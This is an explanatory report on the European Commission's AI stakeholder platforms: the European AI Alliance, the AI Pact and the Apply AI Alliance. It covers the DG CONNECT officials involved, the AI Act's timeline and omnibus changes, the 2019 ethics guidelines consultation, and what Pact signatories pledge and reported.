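# The European AI Alliance and the AI Pact: the European Commission's stakeholder platforms and who ran them

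## What are the European AI Alliance and the AI Pact, and who ran them?

The European AI Alliance was an open online forum on artificial intelligence that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, launched in June 2018. The Commission used the forum and its yearly assemblies to gather views for its High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 outside experts it had appointed as advisers. In October 2025, the Apply AI Alliance replaced the European AI Alliance with a forum centred on the use of AI in industry and public services.

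The AI Pact is a voluntary scheme through which companies prepare for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, before its rules apply to them. The first part, Pillar I, is an open network for sharing advice and experience. Under the second, Pillar II, companies have been signing pledges since September 2024. The Pact was still open to new signatories in mid-2026.

The Commission used the Alliance to collect opinions before the EU had an AI law. Through the Pact, it asks companies to act early on the law that the EU has since passed. The Pact is separate from the 2025 code of practice, a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots). One Commission department ran both the Alliance and the Pact, and some of the same people worked on both.

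### The Commission and its digital department

The Commission proposes EU laws and oversees their application. Each commissioner is a politician with a portfolio and a small personal staff called a cabinet. The permanent civil service works in departments called directorates-general, which are divided into directorates and then into units. Each unit has a name and a code. For example, A1 is the first unit of directorate A.

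DG CONNECT, also written DG CNECT, is the European Commission department responsible for digital policy. According to its own web page, *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, it supports, funds and regulates digital technologies, and enforces the EU's rules for online platforms, digital markets and AI. The same department therefore both promotes and polices AI, which helps to explain why it runs discussion forums and voluntary schemes as well as writing binding rules. Roberto Viola has been its most senior civil servant since 2015, and it had 852 staff in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*.

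### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them. A software firm that builds a credit-scoring tool is a provider, and a bank that uses it to score customers is a deployer. The Act applies to providers that sell into the EU wherever they are based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so American and Asian companies have the same reason to prepare as European ones.

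A company's obligations depend on the risk its AI system poses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary, distinguishes four levels. The highest covers nine practices that the Act bans outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk systems are those used where a mistake can do serious harm, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in products such as surgical robots. Limited-risk systems are mainly subject to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Most AI systems fall at or near the bottom of the scale, where the Act requires little.

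The provider of a high-risk system has the most obligations. It must manage the system's risks, check the quality of the training data, document how the system works, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate and secure. It also needs a quality management system and, before the sale, a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A deployer has fewer obligations. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system's performance and keep its logs.

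These duties take effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU moved several of the dates. The Commission had proposed an amending law, the AI omnibus, in November 2025. The adopted text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

| Date | What applies |
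|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy duty and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over those models, and most remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
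| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in products under EU safety law (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The preamble to the omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards, which tell providers how to meet the high-risk requirements in practice, and to delays in setting up the national bodies and procedures for checking compliance. The National Law Review warned organisations against treating the amendment as a broad pause. As the table shows, the bans and the rules for general-purpose models kept their dates, and the omnibus added another ban.

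The delay still matters for the AI Pact. When the first companies signed in September 2024, the rules for hiring and credit-scoring systems were less than two years away. They are now due more than three years after those signatures, so preparation for them will depend on voluntary promises for 16 months longer than expected.

The omnibus also softened a duty on every provider and deployer, whatever the risk of their systems. The Act had required them to ensure that their staff had AI literacy, the skills to make informed decisions about AI systems. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and the Commission and national governments must help them, for example through training. The preamble names the Apply AI Alliance, the successor to the 2018 forum, as a place to discuss AI literacy with the wider community.

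### The officials behind the Alliance

The European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) record that Khalil Rouhana, Deputy Director-General of DG CONNECT, chaired the opening session of the expert group's first meeting, in Brussels on 27 June 2018. Ten DG CONNECT officials attended. Carl-Christian Buhr, from the cabinet of Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner responsible, told the experts that there was "no time to lose". Lucilla Sioli of DG CONNECT presented a work plan with three deliverables, which were ethics guidelines, an investment strategy and engagement with the Alliance. Her colleague Nathalie Smuha then presented the Alliance, which already had a thousand members. Rouhana announced that Pekka Ala-Pietilä, one of the experts, would chair the group, and handed him the rest of the meeting.

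Formally, the experts steered the Alliance. According to their entry in the Commission's public register of expert groups, copied in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the group was to steer the forum's work, gather participants' views and reflect them in its reports. Commission officials had a larger part than that wording suggests. Before the experts had discussed anything, the Commission had set their deliverables and timetable and divided them into two working groups. Sioli pressed the experts to write blog posts about their work for the platform, and Smuha asked for strong engagement with it.

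The register gave a contact address at unit A1 but did not name the unit or its head. This was very probably the Robotics and Artificial Intelligence unit under Juha Heikkilä. A conference biography, *Juha Heikkilä* (2018), lists him as head of that unit from 2014, and he was at the June meeting. A later profile on the OECD's AI website, also titled *Juha Heikkilä*, describes a unit he used to lead as instrumental in developing the Commission's 2018 AI strategy. The match is an inference from the subject and dates, because the 2018 biography does not give the code A1.

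By 2020 the neighbouring unit, A2, then called Artificial Intelligence Policy Development and Coordination, was doing much of the policy work. Kilian Gross, a German lawyer who had served in the cabinet of Commissioner Günther Oettinger, took charge of it on 16 January 2020, according to the *CV of Kilian Gross* published by ZEW, a German economic research institute. The unit drafted the Commission's White Paper on AI, based on the expert group's work, and in April 2021 it proposed the legal framework that became the AI Act. It is unclear whether responsibility for the Alliance also moved to A2.

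### The Pact and the AI Office

Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, announced the AI Pact in 2023, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. The first companies signed it in September 2024, the month he left the Commission. Henna Virkkunen has held the digital portfolio since December 2024 and is now the commissioner responsible for the Pact.

Below the commissioner, responsibility lies with the AI Office, the part of DG CONNECT that implements the AI Act. The Commission presented it publicly on 29 May 2024. The Office began with five units and has since added one for health. Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence* listed the tasks of the original five. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported the first appointments. Sioli, until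 then Director for AI and Digital Industry, became head of the Office.

| Unit of the AI Office | Main work | Head, with date of report where known |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and Compliance (A2) | Applying the AI Act consistently across the EU | Kilian Gross (June 2024) |
| AI Safety | Security and systemic risks | Matthieu Delescluse (December 2025) |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Support for research and development | Cécile Huet (June 2024) |
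| AI for Societal Good | Uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis | Martin Bailey (June 2024) |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Innovation policy and the uptake of AI by companies | Małgorzata Nikowska (June 2024) |
| AI in Health and Life Science | Medical and genomic data, AI for diagnosis | Saila Rinne |

The source for Rinne's post is *Saila Rinne*, a speaker profile from Luxinnovation, Luxembourg's innovation agency. The AI Safety post was empty for about a year and a half before Matthieu Delescluse filled it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported his appointment in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, adding that the Office still had no lead scientific adviser and that a recent departure would probably bring more changes at the top. The Commission's web page on the Office lists its units but not their heads, so it doesn't show whether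 such changes followed in 2026. DG CONNECT's organisation chart, dated 1 July 2026, is the place to check who holds a post now.

The AI Office has grown quickly. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported Virkkunen's answer to a European Parliament question about the Office's capacity to supervise advanced models. She said that once the Office's full powers took effect in August 2026, its requests for information, and where necessary for access to models, would become mandatory.

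The omnibus widened the Office's remit further. The Office now generally has sole authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from another firm in the same corporate group. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. In these areas it can carry out inspections, impose fines and order a system off the market. A large technology company that joins the Pact is therefore making voluntary promises to an office that may later investigate it. Early contact with the people who will apply the law is useful to such a company, though it may also hesitate to show them its weak points.

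### Which unit runs what

The European Commission's *European AI Office* states that the Office "oversees the AI Pact", and presents the Apply AI Alliance as its main coordination forum for AI providers, industry, academia and the public sector. It does not name a unit responsible for either.

The Regulation and Compliance unit most likely ran the Pact. According to *Kilian Gross* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the unit's core task is to ensure that organisations implement and comply with the AI Act, and it prepares the guidance that companies need for this. Gross gave the first webinar on the AI Act with Irina Orssich and Laura Jugel of the same unit. The IAPP dates his post from 16 June 2024, when the unit became part of the new AI Office, but he had already led the unit, A2, under its older name for more than four years. CPDP's *Kilian Gross*, an undated conference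 profile, also lists him as Deputy Director of the AI Office, which would give him a say beyond his own unit.

A different unit, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, seems to run the Apply AI Alliance. Its staff drafted the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's 2025 plan for spreading the use of AI, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Demur Gaspard*, a profile of the unit's deputy head, Gaspard Demur. This is a weaker inference than the one about the Pact, because the unit could have drafted the strategy without running the forum that goes with it. If it is right, the two live platforms now match how the Office divides its work, with one unit handling compliance and another promoting AI.

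Sioli is the clearest link between the Alliance of 2018 and the Pact. She explained the Alliance's place in the expert group's work at the group's first meeting, and went on to direct the office that oversees the Pact. IHI's *Lucilla Sioli*, a biography from an EU health research partnership, lists the Apply AI Strategy and the implementation of the AI Act among her duties there. Orssich, the other link, attended the 2018 meeting and later took part in the AI Act webinar. Knowledge4Innovation's *Irina Orssich* lists her post before the webinar as Head of Sector for AI Policy in DG CONNECT, responsible for regulatory questions.

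There is less evidence that two of their colleagues ran the platforms. Huet was also present in 2018 and now leads a unit of the AI Office, but her field is research and robotics, and no evidence links her to the Pact in particular. Gross led A2 for most of the Alliance's existence, and his unit used what the expert group produced, but his documented work in those years was on the White Paper and the law, not the forum.

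| Platform | Years | Unit | Officials | Commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Alliance | 2018 to 2025 | A1 at the launch, probably Robotics and Artificial Intelligence | Khalil Rouhana, Lucilla Sioli, Nathalie Smuha; probably Juha Heikkilä as head of unit | Mariya Gabriel at the launch |
| AI Pact | Announced 2023, first pledges 2024, open in mid-2026 | AI Office, probably Regulation and Compliance (A2) | Lucilla Sioli, Kilian Gross, Irina Orssich, Laura Jugel | Thierry Breton, later Henna Virkkunen |
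| Apply AI Alliance | Since October 2025 | AI Office, probably AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Lucilla Sioli; probably Małgorzata Nikowska and Gaspard Demur | Henna Virkkunen |

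## What did the European AI Alliance do, and did it influence policy?

The European AI Alliance let people outside the Commission comment on EU AI policy while officials and experts were still writing it. It had some influence, best documented in the 2019 ethics guidelines, which the expert group revised after receiving more than 500 comments. Non-members could comment too, so it is unclear how much the Alliance's own members influenced the revisions.

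### The launch and the website

The Commission opened the forum on 14 June 2018, the day it appointed the 52 experts from nearly 500 applicants. In *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), it invited anyone interested in AI to join. It promised that the forum's input would go into the experts' recommendations and that members would be able to comment on the draft ethics guidelines.

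The forum grew from a thousand members at the experts' first meeting to 2,656 by 4 February 2019, according to *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance* (Rugani, 2023), a legal scholar's study of the forum. Rugani still relied on that count in 2023, so it is unclear how much the forum grew afterwards.

The forum ran on Futurium, a website that DG CONNECT had built for a project on the digital future between 2011 and 2013 and then kept for experiments in online consultation. To join, people needed an account with EU Login, the Commission's sign-in service, and had to fill in a form. It asked for their country, whether they were joining as individuals or for an organisation, and what kind of interest they represented, with options ranging from industry to churches. Approval usually took a few hours. Members could start discussions, share documents and examples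 of good practice, and write blog posts, which an editorial team checked before publication.

### Who steered whom?

The Commission has given opposite accounts of whether the experts steered the Alliance or the Alliance steered the experts. Its *Call for a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published three months before the launch, gave the experts the formal task of steering the Alliance. Köszegi, a professor of labour science and a member of the group, described her role in the same terms while the draft guidelines were out for comment. A later Commission web page, *The European AI Alliance*, states that the Alliance was created "to steer the work" of the experts. Rugani accepts the later version.

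The earlier documents describe the practice more accurately. Officials and experts chose the questions and deadlines, members sent in answers, and the experts decided what to do with them. Members were advisers and had no power to approve the final text.

### From members' comments to the ethics guidelines

The guidelines were voluntary and meant for people who develop or use AI. The group addressed its other main report, on policy and investment, to the EU's institutions and national governments.

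A few weeks before the experts' workshop of 20 September 2018, officials asked Alliance members for input on five topics:

- trusted AI
- transparency and accountability
- the uptake of AI by industry
- infrastructure for AI
- cases on which to test the ethics guidelines

They received only 40 replies. The forum had had about 1,000 members since June, so at most one member in 25 answered. Sioli reported in *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI* that her team had collected the replies in a single file and presented it to the experts before the workshop. Each topic then had its own session at the workshop. She thought one suggestion, a European certification chain for AI, was worth exploring.

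The consultation on the draft guidelines drew a much bigger response. The experts published the draft on 18 December 2018, with an online form for commenting on each part. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholder Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines* (2018), the deadline was originally 18 January 2019, in time for a meeting between the experts and national governments on 22 January. After many requests, the Commission extended the deadline to 1 February. Comments sent in the extra time came too late for that meeting, but the experts met three more times before they adopted the final text.

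Comments apparently had to go through the consultation form, not just the forum, to reach the experts. On the last day of the consultation, a moderator replied to a member who had criticised the draft in a discussion. The reply, in the European Commission's *Towards a Trustworthy AI "Made in Europe"*, invited the member to send the same comments through the form "so the AI HLEG can consider them".

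Rugani puts the number of contributions at 506. One came from CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, which had nine specialists in ethical, legal and social questions analyse the draft before it sent its formal response.

The final guidelines came out on 8 April 2019, together with a document summarising the comments and how the experts had dealt with them. The fullest account of the revision is by Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She had coordinated the expert group for the Commission, so she knew the process from the inside but also had reason to defend it. She links these changes to the comments:

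| What commenters criticised | What the experts changed |
|---|---|
| The draft mixed up legal and ethical duties | "Trustworthy AI" now had three components instead of two: it had to be lawful, ethical and robust |
| It gave no guidance for cases where principles conflict | A new section covered trade-offs, and ruled out systems for which no ethically acceptable trade-off exists |
| The aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" was too narrow | The framework was to cover AI used in Europe, wherever it was made |
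| The chapters were poorly connected and neglected context | The experts tied the chapters together and said more about how ethical problems vary with the use of AI |
| Only people can be trusted, not machines | A new paragraph extended the idea to the people and organisations behind a system |

In response to the first criticism, the experts set up a small legal task force, which reviewed the whole document. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), an outside comparison of the two versions, supports part of Smuha's account. It found that the final text kept the core of the draft but included more on existing law and on conflicts between principles.

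Rugani also attributes other changes to the consultation. The experts dropped a principle that AI should "do good", added a requirement on social and environmental wellbeing, and aligned their terms with the EU's data protection law. The evidence that the consultation caused these changes is weaker, because he does not show what the commenters had asked for.

The consultation changed the guidelines, but none of the changes can be traced specifically to Alliance members. Anyone could comment through the form, and national governments and the experts themselves also asked for revisions. Neither Smuha nor Rugani attributes a change to a named commenter.

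The comments did not settle the most divisive question, which was whether the guidelines should warn about artificial general intelligence, meaning machines able to learn any intellectual task that a person can. Commenters disagreed, and so did the experts, who argued until the last hour of their last meeting. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that two members of the expert group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if a section on long-term risks stayed in, and the section was reduced to a footnote.

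The guidelines ended with a checklist for developers, which the experts had wanted to test before publication but did not have time to. More than 350 organisations and other stakeholders tested it between June and December 2019 and shared their experience through the Alliance. In July 2020 the experts published a longer version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, with an online tool on the Alliance's website.

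This trial is the forum's clearest link to the AI Act. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it said that the requirements for high-risk systems derived from the guidelines, and it mentioned the trial. Rugani concludes that the high-risk rules were, in a broad sense, a product of public participation. That conclusion is fair only in the broad sense, because the experts had already written the requirements when participants tested a checklist based on them.

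### The assemblies

The Alliance's public meetings drew more people than most of its online exchanges. The Commission says Alliance events typically draw between 500 people in person and 1,000 online. The figures below come from Rugani.

| Assembly | Place | Main subject | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2019 | Brussels | The expert group's reports | Not given |
| 9 October 2020 | Online | Results of the White Paper consultation | More than 1,400 viewers |
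| 14–15 September 2021 | Slovenia | AI policy at a global level | About 2,000 |
| 16–17 November 2023 | Madrid and online | International leadership in trustworthy AI | Not given |

There was no assembly in 2022, though the Commission held two smaller events that year, one of them at the Expo in Dubai.

The first assembly came too late to affect the guidelines, as it took place 11 weeks after the final text came out. According to the European Commission's minutes of the experts' first meeting, Sioli had planned to present the draft at the assembly in early 2019. In December 2018 a moderator still told members that the assembly, then due around March, would be another opportunity for discussion.

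### The White Paper consultation

On 19 February 2020 the Commission published its White Paper on AI, which set out options for a law, and invited comments until 14 June. It received 1,215 contributions. Of these, 406 came from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil society organisations (including 22 trade unions), 152 from academic institutions and 73 from public authorities. The other 72 fitted none of these categories.

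Rugani reports that 42% of respondents asked for a new legal framework and another 33% thought existing law might need changes, while only 3% considered current law sufficient. Respondents disagreed more about the scope of new rules, as 43% wanted to limit new obligations to high-risk uses and 31% had doubts about such a limit. Twenty-eight percent supported a general ban on systems that remotely identify people in public spaces by their faces or other physical features.

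*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) compared answers across types of organisation. It excluded private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents who had not identified themselves, leaving 505 respondents. Businesses made up 40% of this sample, compared with 29% of all contributions. The paper averaged each organisation's answers to six questions about the dangers of AI, on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The average was 3.92 for businesses, 4.39 for academic institutions and 4.60 for non-governmental organisations. Businesses also preferred looser rules than other groups did, and the gap was wider in countries with a strong commercial AI sector. Still, average support for mandatory requirements across all groups was 4.5 out of 5.

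The Commission's page on the Alliance lists this consultation among the forum's contributions to policy. According to the page, answers arrived through an online questionnaire and the Alliance's communication channels, but it does not give the number for each. The consultation was open to the general public, and respondents did not have to join the forum.

The answers did not prompt the decision to legislate either, because Ursula von der Leyen had promised a proposal on AI in 2019, before she took office as Commission president, and the White Paper itself argued for binding rules. The consultation could still affect what the law contained. The 2021 proposal followed the majority in concentrating on high-risk uses. It prohibited remote identification only when police used it live in public spaces, with exceptions.

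Some of the experts also felt that the Commission had not listened to them. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two ethicists from the group criticised the Commission for ignoring its own advisers in the White Paper. The Commission maintains that the group's work largely inspired the paper.

### Too many voices, or the wrong ones?

In a survey of EU AI policy, Stix (2021) praised the forum as a leading attempt at a dialogue across European society, but worried that its large membership might make it hard to manage, "dilute reasonable voices" and so reduce its impact. The survey describes the draft guidelines as still out for consultation, so her concern was a prediction. Early on, the forum had too few contributions rather than too many, with only 40 replies to the request of September 2018. The draft drew 506 comments, but the experts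 summarised and answered them within about two months.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the expert group, made a harsher criticism, aimed more at the group than at the forum. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando had been asked to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry representatives then pressed for the term to be removed, and the final text used "concerns" instead. Metzinger (2019) had already said in slides for a European Parliament event in March that no non-negotiable red lines were left.

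Metzinger called this "ethics washing", meaning prolonging a debate about ethics to delay or prevent binding laws. Haggstrom (2019), who had helped him with some unsuccessful proposals for the text, shared his disappointment. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines vague and short-sighted, but also the best in the world on the subject.

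The group's membership gave the charge some support. Companies supplied 23 of the 52 experts, and Klöver and Fanta counted 26 when they included trade associations. Only four of the experts specialised in ethics. Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also thought industry had too much influence.

Smuha replied that the group worked by consensus, so no faction could impose its views, and that all members signed the guidelines although each had the right to publish a dissent. This answers only part of the complaint, because a consensus rule also helps a faction that wants text removed, which is what Metzinger says happened. Smuha's stronger argument is that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, and an expert group has no power to make binding ones. The guidelines stated that they were no substitute for regulation. In June 2019 the same experts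 recommended that the EU consider mandatory checks on AI systems with a significant effect on people's lives.

Later events mostly support her on this point. The ethics debate did not prevent a law, and the AI Act took up much of Metzinger's list. It bans social scoring, restricts facial recognition and requires some AI systems to be identified as machines, but it does not cover military systems. It is less clear whether the guidelines delayed the law. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, but it delivered its recommendations the following summer, as planned.

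### The Apply AI Alliance

The forum had been set up to inform the expert group, whose mandate ended in July 2020. After that, the forum continued as a place for news, events and examples of good practice. In 2023, Rugani suggested that the Commission turn it into a permanent channel for discussing AI policy, which could, for instance, help decide which uses to ban.

On 8 October 2025 the Commission replaced the European AI Alliance with the Apply AI Alliance, which has a different purpose as part of the Commission's strategy for spreading the use of AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches the Apply AI Alliance to shape European AI policies*.

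Anyone can still join the Alliance and post. The main way to reach policymakers is now through yearly workshops, each on one sector of the economy. The Commission department responsible for the sector organises the workshop and asks participants about obstacles to using AI, such as high costs or a lack of data and expertise. The AI Office uses the answers to prepare possible policy measures, which it presents at an annual gathering.

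To be considered for these events, an organisation has to sign up to the Stakeholders' Catalogue, a directory from which the Commission picks people to invite. Signing up does not guarantee an invitation. The catalogue is closed to individuals and to organisations outside Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The location rule is not entirely clear, because the Commission's "About" page for the forum requires an organisation to have its headquarters in the area, while its policy page only requires it to be "based" there. An American company with a large office in Dublin might qualify under the second wording but not the first.

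The new forum has a clearer procedure than the old one had after 2020, and a narrower subject. It deals mainly with the adoption of AI by industry, which was one of five topics in September 2018 and shared the agenda with trust, transparency and accountability. In 2018, private citizens could answer the experts' questions on the same terms as companies. Now they can post on the website but cannot apply to join the workshops.

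### The Advisory Forum

Broader questions about the AI Act now go to another body, the Advisory Forum. The Act created it to advise the Commission and the AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the law. The Commission could close the European AI Alliance by its own decision, but abolishing the Advisory Forum would require amending the Act.

The AI Act Advisory Forum first met on 19 June 2026. At its second meeting, on 16 November, it adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two years, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese data analytics company, represents the commercial ones. The old Alliance had no such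 arrangement for balancing commercial and non-commercial members.

The Commission still has a large say in what the members talk about. In November the AI Office presented the topics it wanted advice on, and the members split into groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents.

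## What does a company promise under the AI Pact, and is it kept?

A company that signs the AI Pact promises to try to adopt a strategy for governing AI, list the AI systems it makes or uses in high-risk areas, and teach its staff about AI. It can add optional pledges, for example on human oversight or on labelling AI-generated content. None of these promises is legally binding. The Commission says that every signatory had started work by December 2025, but fewer than half had sent in a report by then, and the reports were the companies' own accounts. Many companies clearly did some work, but it is unclear how much, or whether they would have done it without the Pact.

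### From a meeting with Google to the first signatures

On 24 May 2023 Thierry Breton announced that he and Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, had agreed to work with AI developers on a voluntary pact. The AI Act could take up to three years to apply in full, and the success of ChatGPT had made the wait look risky. Breton wanted all major AI companies to take part, European or not. As Liboreiro reported in *'We can't afford to wait'* (2023), Breton told members of the European Parliament that the interim rules would follow the "broad outlines" of the Act. He gave the example of labelling AI systems, which later became an optional pledge.

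The Commission called for expressions of interest in the Pact in November 2023, and more than 550 organisations replied, according to the law firm blog Privacy World. On 6 May 2024 it published more details and urged companies to act on critical parts of the AI Act before the European elections (Covington, *European Commission calls on industry to commit to the AI Pact*). It planned to discuss a first draft of the pledges at workshops in June and July. On 8 July, however, *EU initiative to anticipate compliance with upcoming AI rules* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that more urgent work had pushed everything back to the autumn, with no set timeline.

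The Commission published the draft on 22 July, sooner than that report suggested, took comments until 21 August and scheduled a workshop for 4 September. About 700 companies had shown interest by 1 August (Kroet, 2024, *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law*). The first companies signed on 25 September. heise online's *Preparing for AI Act* put their number at around 115, about a sixth of the number that had shown interest.

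It is hard to tell how far companies shaped the text. The European Commission says the final version reflects their input but does not list the changes. Kroet mentions a new draft with a broader scope, so the Commission may have added pledges along the way. Two law firms summarised the July draft but disagree about the second core commitment. Privacy World describes it as mapping high-risk systems, as in the final text, while Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2024) lists compliance with the EU's rules, which is part of the first commitment in the final text. Neither summary follows the draft's wording closely enough to show whether the Commission softened it.

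### The two pillars

Pillar I is open to anyone, including public bodies, charities and academics, and its members promise nothing. It consists mainly of AI Office webinars. The European Commission's *AI Pact Events* lists two on the structure of the AI Act in late 2024, one on AI literacy in February 2025 and one on the practices the Act bans that April. Members can also share their internal policies with each other, and the AI Office can publish these as examples. In return, the Office learns what organisations find difficult.

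Pillar II is for providers and deployers of any size. The Commission publishes a list of those that sign, and signatories can attend workshops closed to other members of the network.

The Commission describes the pledges as declarations of concrete actions, each with a timeline, but the standard text sets no deadlines for the actions themselves. Under that text, companies may tell the public "in general terms" how they intend to meet their commitments.

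### What the pledges say

The EU AI Office (2024) issued the final text in September 2024. Every signatory makes three core commitments:

- to adopt an AI governance strategy, which should encourage the use of AI in the organisation and work towards compliance with the AI Act
- to map, as far as feasible, the AI systems that it provides or deploys in areas the Act would treat as high-risk
- to promote awareness and AI literacy among its staff and others who handle AI systems on its behalf, taking into account their knowledge and the people the systems affect

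The first commitment is partly a promise to use more AI, which many companies wanted to do anyway. The commitment to map AI systems is more specific. A company cannot prepare for the high-risk rules until it knows which of its systems they cover, and departments in a large firm may have bought such systems without telling each other.

A signatory can then choose some or all of ten optional pledges for developers and seven for deployers, and can add more later.

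| Subject | Pledges for developers | Pledges for deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and adopt policies to reduce them | Map foreseeable risks to the rights of people the system affects |
| Human oversight | Put measures in place for high-risk systems | Put measures in place for high-risk systems |
| Data and records | Adopt policies for good training and test data; build in logging | None |
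| Information about the system | Tell deployers how to use it and where its limits lie | Explain decisions that harm a person's health, safety or rights; tell workers and their representatives about AI in the workplace |
| Contact with people | Design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI | Tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| AI-generated content | Make it detectable, for example with watermarks; give deployers the means to label it | Label deepfakes, and texts on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for |

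These optional pledges follow the AI Act closely but leave out some of its most demanding parts. None covers the conformity assessment or quality management system that the Act requires from providers of high-risk systems, or the accuracy and security of those systems.

The wording also gives companies a lot of leeway. They agree to make "best efforts to meet or contribute to" the commitments, so an honest but unsuccessful attempt is enough. The mapping and all the optional pledges apply only "to the extent feasible", and the optional pledges apply only if they are also relevant to a company's future obligations. The text defines none of these terms. Some caution was reasonable, because the technical standards for high-risk systems did not exist when the first companies signed. But the qualifiers make it very difficult for an outsider to show that a company has broken its commitments.

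*Conformitate timpurie și angajamente proactive* (Wilhelm and Bellon, 2024), a guide for a European federation of data protection officers, notes that companies face no penalties for breaking their pledges. It adds that keeping them earns no presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities will not assume that a signatory complies with the AI Act. Providers that follow the EU's harmonised technical standards will get that presumption. The Pact instead offers signatories publicity, advice and contact with the AI Office.

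A footnote excludes the requirements for general-purpose AI models from the pledges and leaves them mostly to codes of practice. A chatbot developer can pledge to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but its pledges don't cover how it tests the underlying model.

Each promise also ends when the matching part of the AI Act starts to apply. For AI literacy, this happened on 2 February 2025, just over four months after the first signatures. A company that joined after that date was promising something the law already required.

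### An example: a bank with two AI systems

Suppose a bank signs the Pact. It has built a chatbot that answers customers' questions and bought a tool that ranks job applications. It is both the provider and the deployer of the chatbot, but only the deployer of the ranking tool. Like this bank, 63% of signatories both provide and deploy AI.

The CV tool is high-risk, while the chatbot is mainly subject to transparency duties. If the bank used its chatbot to decide who gets a loan, the chatbot would become high-risk too.

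| | Customer chatbot | CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Core pledges | Include it in the governance strategy; train the staff who run it | List it as high-risk; include it in the strategy; train the recruiters who use it |
| Optional pledges | Design it so that customers know it is a machine; mark its output as AI-generated | Have people oversee it; map the risks to applicants' rights; explain its part in a rejection; tell workers and their representatives |
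| AI Act | Telling customers, since 2 August 2026; marking output, since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones | From 2 December 2027: follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs |

The core pledges would not change how either system works. The bank would know that its CV tool is high-risk and its recruiters would have some training, but they could go on using the tool as before. The mapping might still be worth the effort if the bank found a system nobody had thought about, such as an old credit-scoring program in another department.

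The optional pledges make more difference, especially to job applicants. A bank that made them in September 2024 would have promised to oversee the CV tool and explain its decisions long before the high-risk rules apply. Its pledges on the chatbot would have preceded the law by less time, because the transparency rules already apply. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) says businesses that use generative AI should check that their systems can meet the marking rules, including for chatbot responses.

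### What signatories reported after a year

Signatories agree to report on their progress 12 months after the Commission publishes their commitments. According to Wilhelm and Bellon, a report should describe what the company has done, what went well, what was difficult and what it plans next. The pledge text does not provide for an audit of these reports.

The Commission announced the first results on 15 December 2025. The European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) gives these figures:

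- 3,265 companies and organisations in the Pact, up from more than 1,000 in the open network in November 2024
- more than 230 companies that had signed pledges
- seven webinars, with over 36,000 views in total
- 105 progress reports

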